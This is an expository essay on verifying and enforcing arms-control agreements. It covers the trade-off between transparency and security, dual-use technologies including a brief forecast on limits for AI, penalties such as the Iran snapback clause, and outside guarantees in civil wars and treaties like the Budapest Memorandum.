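In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other might monitor it. Three quantities decide how tempting it is to arm. A secret effort costs k, succeeds with probability λ in each period, and if it succeeds leaves the state better off by G than if the other side had punished it. If the effort fails, the monitoring side detects it with probability τ. The agreement saves the two states V between them by sparing them an arms race or a war, and δ is the discount factor from the repeated game. A deal can hold only if

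δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]V ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the largest reward for compliance that the state could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is what it expects to gain by cheating. With δ = 0.9, V = 2, G = 5 and k = 0.1, an effort with a 10 per cent chance of success requires a detection probability of about 0.10, and one with a 30 per cent chance requires 0.56. States therefore need to monitor weapons more closely when a violator could build them quickly.

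This condition sets a minimum level of openness, and security sets a maximum. As a state opens up, the monitoring side learns more about its defences and can expect to do better in a war, until the monitoring side would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. When the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible. If inspectors could learn nothing except whether the state was complying, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because a side that was cheated but had perfect information would be no worse off militarily than without the agreement.

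Iraq after 1991 shows how inspections can seem to threaten a government's survival. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. To confirm that the programmes had stopped, the United States needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office guarded him. Such access could also have helped Washington, which was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing whether inspections would endanger the regime. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons.

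Britain had similar worries between the world wars. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and a minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". France would not accept limits on armies or air forces without inspections, so the powers never agreed on any. They did limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. Spies could not detect small excesses in tonnage, as Japan's overweight cruisers showed, but naval planners cared less about those.

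Negotiators can sometimes limit what inspectors learn. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The INF Treaty of 1987 used more limited visits. At one Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Under New START, covers over the warheads likewise let inspectors check compliance without seeing the warheads' design. A neutral inspectorate could report only whether a state complies, but both sides would have to trust it to report honestly and to keep spies out.

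Coe and Vaynman note that arming in their three settings accounts for almost 40 per cent of the world total over two centuries. That shows how important the cases are, but not that the trade-off caused all the arming. Their claim that the Iraq War would have been avoided without the trade-off is also open to doubt, since some American officials wanted Saddam gone whatever the inspectors found.

Other scholars put politics first. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before verification matters, and that they currently are not. Vaynman's 2026 book stresses domestic politics, arguing that a change of leader or social unrest in one country can create the uncertainty that makes rivals willing to cooperate, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

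### Weapons that look like civilian goods

The trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 military technologies, nearly all of which also have civilian uses. It assesses how easily an observer can tell the military version of each from the civilian one, and how widely armies and economies use the technology. Inspectors need a closer look when the two versions are similar, and that look exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

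Several technologies changed over time, so the study covers 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, such as long-range missiles after 1970. Limits are easiest here. | 16 cases, such as warships and aircraft. States rely on intelligence or restrict inspections. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, such as nuclear technology. Limits need intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, such as drones and cyber weapons. States have agreed almost no limits. |

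Nuclear technology shows why civilian use alone does not rule out an agreement. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need to go inside. But nuclear plants are separate from most other military and industrial activity, so inspectors who visit them learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but they did not mention wider military risks. They also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

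In the 1960s, intelligence agencies could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon fairly easily, but a decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. By then, both armed forces and businesses depended on satellites. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet side wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Reagan administration concluded in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian systems.

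The two studies explain the 1972 missile freeze differently. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze in 1964, when Washington demanded inspections, but agreed to one in 1972 without them. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American intelligence could already see the main Soviet launch sites in 1962 but could not tell the space programme from the missile force. By 1971 it could, because the Soviet Union had put its missiles in silos and built different rockets for space. Both changes probably helped, but we cannot tell from a single case which mattered more.

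The classification involves a good deal of judgement. Vaynman and Volpe scored the technologies themselves, and their most promising group contains only two cases. They also count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory because nobody could verify compliance, even though states did sign it. That is reasonable for judging whether a treaty works, but less so for judging whether states will agree to one.

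Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to join the hardest group, because an observer would need to examine an AI system's inner workings to identify its purpose, and armies and companies will use AI for almost everything. They suggest limiting what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess, although other states could then respond only after the harm was done. Their forecast covers AI systems and algorithms. Their study excludes components such as microprocessors, so it does not test whether states could verify a limit on AI chips, which inspectors can at least count.

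## Penalties after a breach is found

When inspectors find a breach, other governments still have to decide how to respond. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?" that a government thinking of cheating weighs the response it expects as well as the chance of discovery. Even near-certain detection will not stop a government that believes it can discourage, get around or live with the response.

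### Why the response is often weak

*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) lists four possible consequences of a detected violation: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further.

Iklé thought world opinion was weak because "memory is so short", as Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. He expected sanctions to affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones. He also thought sanctions would be hard to sustain, because the injured country might care more about its long-term policies than about punishing a past violation.

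He thought restorative military measures were a poor deterrent. If the other parties only resume arming, a violator is no worse off than it would have been without the agreement, and it gains if they fail to notice or respond. This argument is strongest for a state that gets little from the agreement, because a state that values it, like those in the repeated game, loses something when it ends.

Iklé therefore wanted the injured country to go beyond restoration, and to show in advance that it would make a "double sacrifice" by spending more on defence and accepting the risk of a faster arms race. This asks a lot of voters in a democracy, and Iklé thought they would accept it only if the evidence struck them as authoritative and impartial. But the best evidence often comes from spies and satellites that a government does not want to reveal.

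Penalties are also harder to impose when they depend on an alliance or other coalition. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members little interest in Iraq's, because neither group felt threatened. Governments may also find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to act on it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins, known as "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. It failed to convince many friendly governments, and Roberts thought the episode damaged the credibility of later American accusations.

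*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) examines four violations that other governments had detected: Germany's breaches of the Versailles treaty, a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq's obstruction of disarmament after 1991, and North Korea's nuclear programme. In all but the Soviet case, the violator generally cared more about continuing than other governments cared about stopping it. Because all four cases are violations, as the study acknowledges, they cannot show how often fear of a response kept a state from cheating.

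The Krasnoyarsk radar is the only one of the four cases that ended peacefully with the violator back in compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward, and American satellites found this one deep inside Siberia in 1983. Soviet leaders must have expected it to be found, since nobody can hide a building of that size, and Koch and colleagues conclude that they expected a response they could accept. The United States demanded the radar's removal for more than six years, and in 1988 it refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the matter was settled. Mikhail Gorbachev's government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States was withholding a treaty Gorbachev wanted, and it didn't need to keep a coalition united. Koch and colleagues doubt that America's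 allies would have kept up the demand for so long if they had been parties to the ABM Treaty.

### The INF dispute

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspections ended in 2001, but the ban had no end date. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, after raising the matter privately the year before. It repeated the finding in its 2015, 2016 and 2017 compliance reports, according to Russia Matters.

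Some Americans wanted to retaliate at once by leaving the INF Treaty or other arms treaties, as Acton (2014) noted in *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Russian Cheating Is Not New* argued instead that withdrawal would make Russia's plans easier to carry out, and that patient pressure had worked over Krasnoyarsk. The Obama administration chose pressure. Russia denied the violation, made accusations of its own and had begun deploying the missile by early 2017. That December, the Trump administration restricted exports to two Russian firms and began research on an American missile of the same class.

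American officials did not publicly identify the Russian missile they said violated the INF Treaty, the 9M729, until late 2017. A year later they explained how Russia had disguised its range. Russia had tested the missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then over shorter distances from a mobile launcher on land. NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the accusation in December 2018, more than four years after Washington made it. The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the American military tested a ground-launched cruise missile.

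Iklé predicted most of this. The evidence was secret, the allies took years to agree, and the eventual response was restorative. That response probably did not hurt Russia much, because Vladimir Putin had complained since 2007 that the treaty bound his country while its neighbours built such missiles. But the slow response may also have reflected a judgement that the stakes were modest. The United States could reach the same targets with missiles launched from ships and aircraft, which the treaty permitted.

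### When a penalty is too severe

Negotiators who expect a weak response may not solve the problem by writing a harsher penalty into the treaty, because a penalty deters only in proportion to the chance that somebody will carry it out. Suppose a limited trade sanction would cost the violator 20 and the other parties are 90 per cent likely to impose it. The violator's expected loss is 18. If a total embargo would cost the violator 100 but hurt the other parties so much that they are only 10 per cent likely to impose it, the expected loss is 10.

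Parties also demand more proof before imposing a severe penalty. A government that would suspend a trade privilege on good evidence will want near-certainty before it starts a war or bankrupts a neighbour, and the delay gives the violator more time. A treaty whose only penalty is very large may therefore leave small breaches unpunished, and a state can commit many of them one after another.

A threat is useless, however willing the punisher is, if its target cannot understand it or control its own behavior. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, gave the example of an owner telling a puppy that he will beat it to death if it wets the floor. The owner probably won't bother to make such a threat. A government that cannot control its own army or companies is in much the same position as the puppy. Schelling also noted that a state can gain some credibility by seeming a little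 impulsive. Negotiators have looked for safer ways to make threats credible, by deciding on the penalty in advance so that imposing it doesn't depend on anyone's resolve later.

### Snapback in the Iran nuclear deal

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, including a cap of 3.67 per cent on uranium enrichment, in return for relief from sanctions. The other participants were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. In Resolution 2231, the Security Council endorsed the deal and lifted its own sanctions.

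To impose sanctions, the Council normally needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia or China could have protected Iran if it broke the deal. The resolution prevented this with a *snapback* clause. Any participant state could notify the Council of another's "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution *continuing* the sanctions relief, or the old sanctions would return. A veto would therefore bring the sanctions back instead of blocking them. The deal also had its own dispute procedure, which took up to 35 days and was supposed to come first.

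The United States tried to use the clause in August 2020, two years after President Trump left the deal. It argued that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Security Council members objected or withheld support, and the Council did not act on the US notice.

Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, in response to the American withdrawal. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). That stockpile contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the "significant quantity" that inspectors treat as roughly enough for one bomb. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the clause was due to expire.

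Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) explains that South Korea put forward the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted because it held the Council's presidency. The resolution failed on 19 September. A week later the Council rejected an extension of the relief by nine votes to four, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Neither defeat required a veto. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

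The three governments took six years to decide to trigger snapback, and the automatic process then took thirty days. They had started the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but held back while they tried to negotiate. They had reason to save snapback because it was their last large threat and restored every sanction at once.

Russia, China and Iran deny that the sanctions came back. They argue that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and so lost the right to invoke the clause, and that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. According to Security Council Report, the Europeans reply that their notice was valid and that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions have lapsed. The UN Secretariat sided with the Europeans in practice by putting the old sanctions list back online. Iran repeated its position in a letter of 2 December 2026, objecting to another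 report on a resolution it considers expired (Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026)).

The legal dispute matters because sanctions need people to run them. When the sanctions returned, a Council committee to oversee them and a panel of experts to investigate violations were also restored. But the Council appoints the panel by consensus, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. Russia and China rejected eight candidates in April 2026, and the committee still had no chair in September, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). On 17 September the two countries vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate. The drafters in 2015 had reversed the veto so that it could not block the return of the sanctions, but members could still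 use it to block the bodies that would monitor them.

Behnam Ben Taleblu, an analyst who favours pressure on Iran, told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge snapback by whether Western governments could recreate the panel. By that test, snapback has failed so far. Britain maintains that the sanctions still bind every UN member, and Sputnik's *G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA* (2026) reported that the G7 governments promised in November 2026 to apply them. One option, according to The Siasat Daily, is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one Western and Asian governments set up after a Russian veto ended the panel on North Korea in 2024. Such a team can publish evidence, but it cannot make Russia or China stop selling weapons to Iran.

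Snapback has not brought Iran back into compliance either. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and a second war began on 28 February 2026, so nobody can isolate the effect of the sanctions. Since February, inspectors have worked only at the Bushehr power plant. The United States and the three European governments said in November that the agency had lost track of Iran's enriched uranium for about eighteen months, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. Iran, Russia and China answered that full inspections could resume only once attacks and threats ended.

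A better clause would define who may trigger it, set smaller penalties for smaller breaches, and appoint and fund the monitors in advance. It would still depend on governments being willing to impose the sanctions.

### Exclusion from benefits

Other parties can also punish a state by shutting it out of a benefit they provide together. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro call this *outcasting*. It requires no force, because the other parties only have to stop dealing with that state.

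The Montreal Protocol used customs rules to penalize states that stayed outside the treaty. It limited ozone-destroying chemicals, including the CFCs used in refrigerators and spray cans. From 1990 its parties banned imports of CFCs from states outside the treaty, and from 1993 they banned exports to them. Further rules covered products that contained the chemicals, such as air conditioners. The parties could exempt an outside state that proved it was obeying the limits. The treaty set the dates when the penalties began, and customs officers enforced them without a new political decision about each country.

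Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Its limits on trade with non-members probably helped, because a country that exported refrigerators would have lost much of its market by staying out. But developing countries also received money to change their factories, and chemical companies found substitutes, so it is hard to say how much the limits achieved alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits trade with non-members. As Roberts describes, its members may not sell them certain chemicals, including some with important industrial uses.

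These rules give states a reason to join, which is different from punishing a member that cheats. Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other parties recommended limits on its exports and made financial help depend on progress, and Russia closed its last CFC plants in 2000. China's case was harder because the breach was hidden. In 2018 scientists reported that the atmosphere contained more of the banned chemical CFC-11 than it should have, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China. China closed illegal factories and emissions fell again, but the other parties never seriously considered cutting off a country of that size.

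Exclusion works when the members control something the violator needs and cannot get elsewhere. It fails if one important supplier stays out, for example to protect its exporters' sales. A state with a large market can also threaten to exclude the punishing states from that market in return.

### Deposits and collateral

States could post collateral, as borrowers do when a lender doubts them, by placing money, gold or securities with a neutral bank. The bank would pay the collateral to the other parties after a finding of breach. The injured party would not have to persuade its allies to agree on sanctions, and payment could follow within days of the finding.

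The deposit would have to be large. From the deterrence condition in the section on verification, a penalty c deters a gain of b if

c ≥ b(1 − p)/p,

where p is the chance of detection. If cheating is worth $10 billion and p is 0.5, the deposit must be at least $10 billion. If p falls to 0.2, it must be $40 billion. If there is also a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm that costs an honest party its deposit, the figure doubles to $80 billion. An honest party should get its deposit back with interest, but it might not want to risk that much on somebody else's judgement.

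Under the Algiers Accords of 1981, which ended the hostage crisis between Iran and the United States, money deposited in advance was a more reliable security than a promise to deposit more. The accords set up a tribunal for claims between the two countries and placed $1 billion of Iranian money in an account at a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank. When the tribunal ruled for an American claimant, the bank paid from the account. Iran also promised to refill the account whenever the balance fell below $500 million. The balance fell below that level in 1992, Iran did not restore it, and in 2000 the tribunal found that Iran had broken its promise.

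That arrangement was possible because the United States had already frozen Iran's assets, so Iran was getting most of its money back rather than handing any over. It also covered debts, and a tribunal can put a dollar figure on a debt but not on a decisive weapon.

Governments seldom agree to pledge assets. A pledge requires a holder that neither side can bribe or threaten, and a judge whose finding both will accept. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, which probably made other states warier of keeping assets where a rival can reach them. A rich party would also have to deposit more than a poor one to feel the same loss.

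Territory can serve as collateral too. Under the Treaty of Versailles, Allied troops were to occupy the Rhineland for fifteen years as a guarantee that Germany would carry out the treaty, leaving in stages if it did. They left in 1930, nearly five years early, in the hope of better relations. The Allies therefore no longer held the territory as collateral when Hitler announced German rearmament in 1935.

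### National laws and courts

Because treaties bind states but individuals commit the violations, a treaty can require each party to make the forbidden conduct a crime under its own law, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Prosecutors can then charge an official or a company without any decision by foreign governments, and police can make arrests as soon as they have evidence.

National courts can impose penalties that people fear. In 2005 a Dutch court sentenced the businessman Frans van Anraat to fifteen years in prison for complicity in war crimes, because he had sold Iraq the raw material for mustard gas. The sales had ended in 1988, so the punishment came too late to protect the victims. National law can also help detect breaches. In 2016 Princess Cruise Lines agreed to pay $40 million in the United States for illegally dumping oily waste, which a newly hired engineer had reported.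 American law lets a court give such informants up to half of certain fines.

Even independent courts may refuse to enforce an international duty that their legislature has not turned into law. In 2004 the International Court of Justice told the United States to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans on death row, because the authorities had not informed them of their right to consular help. The US Supreme Court decided in 2008 that this judgment did not bind American courts without an act of Congress, and Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, that August. Negotiators can reduce this risk by requiring each party to pass its implementing law before the treaty takes effect.

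National law is least useful when the government breaks the agreement. Soviet prosecutors would not have charged the managers of the biological weapons programme, because the leadership that had ordered it also controlled the courts. In such a state, a domestic ban restrains private firms and disobedient officials, but not the government.

A country can also commit itself by law to punishing others. A 1994 American law required the president to impose sanctions on any state, apart from the five recognised nuclear powers, that tested a nuclear device. India and Pakistan both tested devices in May 1998, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions on India two days after its first test. By July, Congress had exempted food exports because American farmers were about to lose wheat sales to Pakistan. In October, it let the president waive most of the other sanctions. President Bush lifted the remaining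 sanctions over the tests in September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

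## Guarantees by outside states

Penalties often fail because the governments that should impose them have other priorities when the time comes. The parties can try to avoid this by finding an outside guarantor, which might promise to send troops, supply weapons or cut off aid.

### How a guarantee works

A guarantee adds a penalty for breaching an agreement. Like any other penalty, it deters a state only to the extent that the state expects someone to impose it.

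A guarantee also reassures the side that will be vulnerable. Suppose the rebels in a civil war would gain 10 from a peace settlement, compared with fighting on, but would lose 100 if the government attacked after they had disarmed. They should sign only if they put the chance of an attack at no more than 1 in 11. A guarantor can make an attack less likely and limit the damage if one happens. If its troops reduced the rebels' loss from 100 to 20, the rebels could accept a chance of up to 1 in 3. A party that feels safer also has less reason to hide weapons as insurance.

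Diplomats often distinguish a guarantee from an *assurance*. A state that gives an assurance usually makes a promise about its own conduct, for example that it will not attack or will consult the others in a crisis. A guarantor promises to act if someone else breaks the agreement. A guarantor also differs from a monitor, who reports what the parties do, and a mediator, who helps them agree on terms. Neither of these has to fight or pay if the agreement fails.

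### What a guarantor needs

*The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) sets out the conditions for a credible guarantee. The guarantor needs an interest of its own in the outcome, such as investments, an alliance or old colonial ties. It must be willing to use force and strong enough to punish whichever side breaks the agreement. It also has to show its resolve, for example by stationing troops at borders or munitions sites, or by getting advance approval at home for further action.

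A simple condition connects these points. A guarantor will keep its promise if

I + A ≥ F,

where I is what it gains by protecting the agreement, A is what it would lose by abandoning its promise, and F is the cost of acting. If a military response would cost 50 and the guarantor's own interest is worth only 20, it will act only if going back on its word would cost it at least 30.

The settlement that ended white rule in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, shows how a small force can help. In 1979 the black nationalist guerrillas agreed to gather at assembly points, where the Rhodesian army could easily have attacked them. They signed only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops there. The troops could not have defeated the Rhodesian army, but any attack on the guerrillas would probably have killed some of the troops and drawn Britain into the conflict. Strategists call such a force a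 *tripwire*. Robert Mugabe, one of the guerrilla leaders, later called the arrangement "really vital".

A guarantor does not have to be neutral. Many white Rhodesians thought Britain favoured them, and Walter argued that this belief made them more confident of surviving the transition. But a guarantor with strong interests of its own may pursue them at the parties' expense. Syria sent 30,000 troops to Lebanon in 1976 as part of a peace agreement and kept forces there until 2005.

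### Evidence from civil wars

Walter studied civil wars because the problem of vulnerability is worst in them. After a war between states, each side can keep its army and retreat behind its own border. The two sides in a civil war have to merge or disband their forces, and neither can then defend itself or punish the other for cheating. Between 1940 and 1990, 55 per cent of wars between states ended in negotiation, but only 20 per cent of civil wars did.

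She examined 41 civil wars that ended in those years. She counted a settlement as successful if both sides had negotiated it, it left the opposition intact and it ended the war for at least five years. A guarantee was weak if it consisted only of a public promise to intervene, moderate if the guarantor sent at least 500 soldiers, and strong if it sent at least 10,000. Her results break down as follows:

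| | Successful settlement | No successful settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Outside guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| Serious talks, no guarantee | 2 | 9 |
| No serious talks | 0 | 24 |

The correlation between guarantees and success was 0.84 across all 41 wars and 0.78 in the 17 with serious talks. Mediation had a much weaker correlation with success, 0.26 across all the wars and almost zero in the 17. Longer and bloodier wars were more likely to reach a settlement, but this relationship disappeared among the wars with serious talks. Walter concluded that heavy losses lead enemies to negotiate but do not make them trust each other enough to disarm.

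Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970 reached settlements without a guarantor. The leaders in both countries had fought largely with forces whose loyalty they had to buy or negotiate, so they did not have to go through the dangerous transition of disbanding their own armies.

Parties that keep some means of protecting themselves need less help from outside. Settlements with strong outside guarantees had vague political terms. In Lebanon in 1958, 14,000 American troops backed a deal that did little more than create a coalition cabinet. In Sudan in 1972, the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie offered the southern rebels little more than his word, but the settlement gave the south a regional government with its own tax revenue, and southern soldiers made up half of the army's southern command.

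These results depend on a few cases and some generous coding. Walter counted Lebanon's 1976 agreement as a success, although most historians date the country's civil war from 1975 to 1990. Sudan's settlement passed the five-year test, but the war resumed in 1983. If both were counted as failures, settlements with a guarantee would still have succeeded much more often, in four of six cases compared with two of the eleven attempts without one.

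The results are also weak evidence of how well a promise works without troops, because Sudan was the only case in which the guarantor sent none. In Chad in 1979, three African states were supposed to send a neutral force, but it did not arrive on schedule and the settlement collapsed. Walter's table counts Chad among the wars without a guarantee, so the table mostly shows what happened when guarantors sent troops.

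In *Committing to Peace*, Walter later extended her data to 1992 and again found that civil wars rarely ended in settlements without active outside help. Other scholars have looked for ways to rely less on such help. *Mediation Resources Peace Agreements* (2024), a review of research since her article, lists power-sharing, measures that make cheating on a ceasefire less worthwhile, and reforms across many areas of policy.

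*Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* examines whether a guarantor must be ready to use force, and the region's experience gives reason to doubt it. El Salvador's government and rebels made peace in 1992 with the help of United Nations observers and police, without a combat force behind them, and the war has not resumed. Walter had excluded that settlement because it was less than five years old.

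### Ceasefires between states, and the choice of cases

A guarantee may add less to a treaty between states that keep their armies than the civil-war evidence suggests. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), the political scientist Page Fortna studied 48 ceasefires in wars between states from 1946 to the late 1990s. She used *hazard analysis*, which estimates how likely war is to resume at each point, given that peace has lasted until then.

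Some ceasefires would last regardless of their terms, so Fortna controlled for how decisive the victory had been, how costly the war was and how strong the two sides were. Stronger agreements were still associated with longer peace. Demilitarised zones, explicit third-party guarantees, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes all affected how long peace lasted. But governments often adopt several of these measures together, and 48 cases are too few to separate their effects with much precision.

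A further objection is that guarantors may choose the easier cases. If outside states offer help only when they expect peace to hold anyway, guarantees will look effective even if they do nothing. Walter responded by rerunning her tests on the 17 wars with serious talks, where a settlement was already conceivable. She also pointed out that the parties usually settled political and economic questions first and then argued hardest over security, which they would hardly have done if guarantees did not matter to them. In Uganda in 1985, the two sides agreed on how to share power and build a joint army. Britain and Canada then declined to join the peacekeeping force, and nobody carried out the accord. This failure fits her theory, but Britain and Canada may have declined because they expected the accord to fail.

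In *Peace Time*, Fortna found that states usually put more effort into a ceasefire when peace is harder to achieve. A simple comparison of strong and weak agreements would therefore understate the benefit of strong ones. In *Does peacekeeping work*, Fortna also accounted for where peacekeepers were sent after civil wars, and still found that peacekeeping helped.

Dwyer (2017) argued in *Window for Peace* that guarantors step in more readily when they think the parties prefer a settlement, which would make guarantees look more effective than they are. Both patterns can be real, since enemies who have fought a terrible war may also be tired of it. Studies of peacekeepers cannot fully answer the question for guarantors, because a state risks much less by sending observers than by promising to fight.

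*Why Peace endures* (Caplan 2017) notes that scholars still disagree about what makes peace last. It cites a study by Caroline Hartzell, Matthew Hoddie and Donald Rothchild that linked the most durable civil-war settlements to third-party security guarantees, long wars, earlier democratic government and self-rule for threatened groups. Guarantees probably help, but how much is uncertain, and averages are a poor guide to cases where the likely violator is a great power.

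### Belgium: a promise kept too late to deter

Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830. In the Treaty of London of 1839, Britain, France, Prussia, Austria and Russia guaranteed its independence and permanent neutrality. Britain had a strong interest in keeping Belgium neutral, because a hostile power in Belgium's ports could threaten to invade Britain.

When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, Britain made the promise more specific. It signed a treaty with each, agreeing that if either invaded Belgium, Britain would help the other defend it. Both armies stayed out of Belgium.

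Britain did nothing similar in 1914. Germany's war plan sent most of its army through Belgium to reach northern France quickly. The British cabinet was divided over whether to fight, but on 2 August it decided that a substantial violation of Belgian neutrality would force it to act. Germany sent Belgium an ultimatum the same evening and invaded on 4 August, and Britain declared war that night. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, complained to the British ambassador that Britain was going to war over "a scrap of paper".

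Britain therefore honoured its guarantee, but the guarantee had not prevented the invasion. The guarantee was vague about what Britain would do, and British ministers had avoided a clear threat while Berlin could still change its plans. Britain could also do little at first. It sent about 100,000 men, while Germany had about 1.5 million in the west, and German generals expected to defeat France before British strength could matter. A clearer warning in July might have made the German chancellor more cautious, but the generals had no other plan ready for a war in the west.

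Historians disagree about how much the treaty influenced Britain. It persuaded several reluctant ministers and much of the public, but the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, also wanted to prevent the defeat of France. Britain treated Luxembourg differently. The powers had guaranteed its neutrality collectively in 1867, and British ministers took this to mean that none of them had to act unless all did. Germany occupied Luxembourg on 2 August 1914, and Britain did not go to war over it. Because Prussia was one of the guarantors, the ministers' reading left the others with no obligation to act against a German invasion.

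### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give them up and join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum with it on 5 December 1994. They promised to:

- respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders;
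- refrain from force against it, except in self-defence or otherwise in line with the UN Charter;
- refrain from economic coercion;
- seek immediate Security Council action to help Ukraine if it suffered aggression, or a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used";
- not use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies in alliance with a nuclear state;
- consult if questions arose about these commitments.

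Most of these promises concern the signatories' own conduct. None commits Britain or the United States to defend Ukraine, arm it or punish an invader. The memorandum also sets up no monitors and no procedure for deciding whether a breach has occurred. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" in the English text because they did not want to imply the kind of military commitment the United States had made to NATO allies. The Ukrainian and Russian texts use words that normally mean "guarantees", so Ukrainians could easily believe they had received more than assurances.

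Russia seized Crimea in early 2014. Ukraine asked for consultations, and the American and British foreign ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris that March. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was in the city but did not attend. Russia also vetoed a Security Council resolution rejecting the Crimean referendum it backed. Britain and the United States had done what the memorandum required of them. Their later sanctions and weapons deliveries went further but did not stop Russia from invading the rest of Ukraine in 2022.

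Ukraine's benefits from the deal included nuclear fuel and better relations with the West, and keeping the warheads would have been expensive and risky. But the memorandum did not oblige any state to defend Ukraine, and the most likely attacker was one of the signatories.

### Egypt and Israel

Egypt and Israel fought four major wars between 1948 and 1973. In their peace treaty of March 1979, Israel agreed to return the Sinai peninsula, which it had captured in 1967. It completed its withdrawal in 1982. The two states have not fought a war since signing the treaty.

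The treaty makes a surprise attack difficult. Egypt may keep up to 22,000 troops in western Sinai, lightly armed border units in the middle, and only police in the strip next to Israel. Israel accepted a much narrower zone on its side, with no more than 4,000 troops and no tanks. To attack, an Egyptian army would have to cross more than 100 kilometres of desert in full view of Israel.

An international force watches the zones. The 1979 treaty barred Egypt and Israel from removing the force unilaterally, because in May 1967 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had told United Nations peacekeepers to leave Sinai. They left, and war began within three weeks. The Soviet Union would not let the Security Council provide the force required by the treaty, so in 1981 Egypt and Israel created the Multinational Force and Observers outside the UN. President Jimmy Carter had promised to arrange such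 a force if the UN failed to act, and the United States has supplied the largest contingent.

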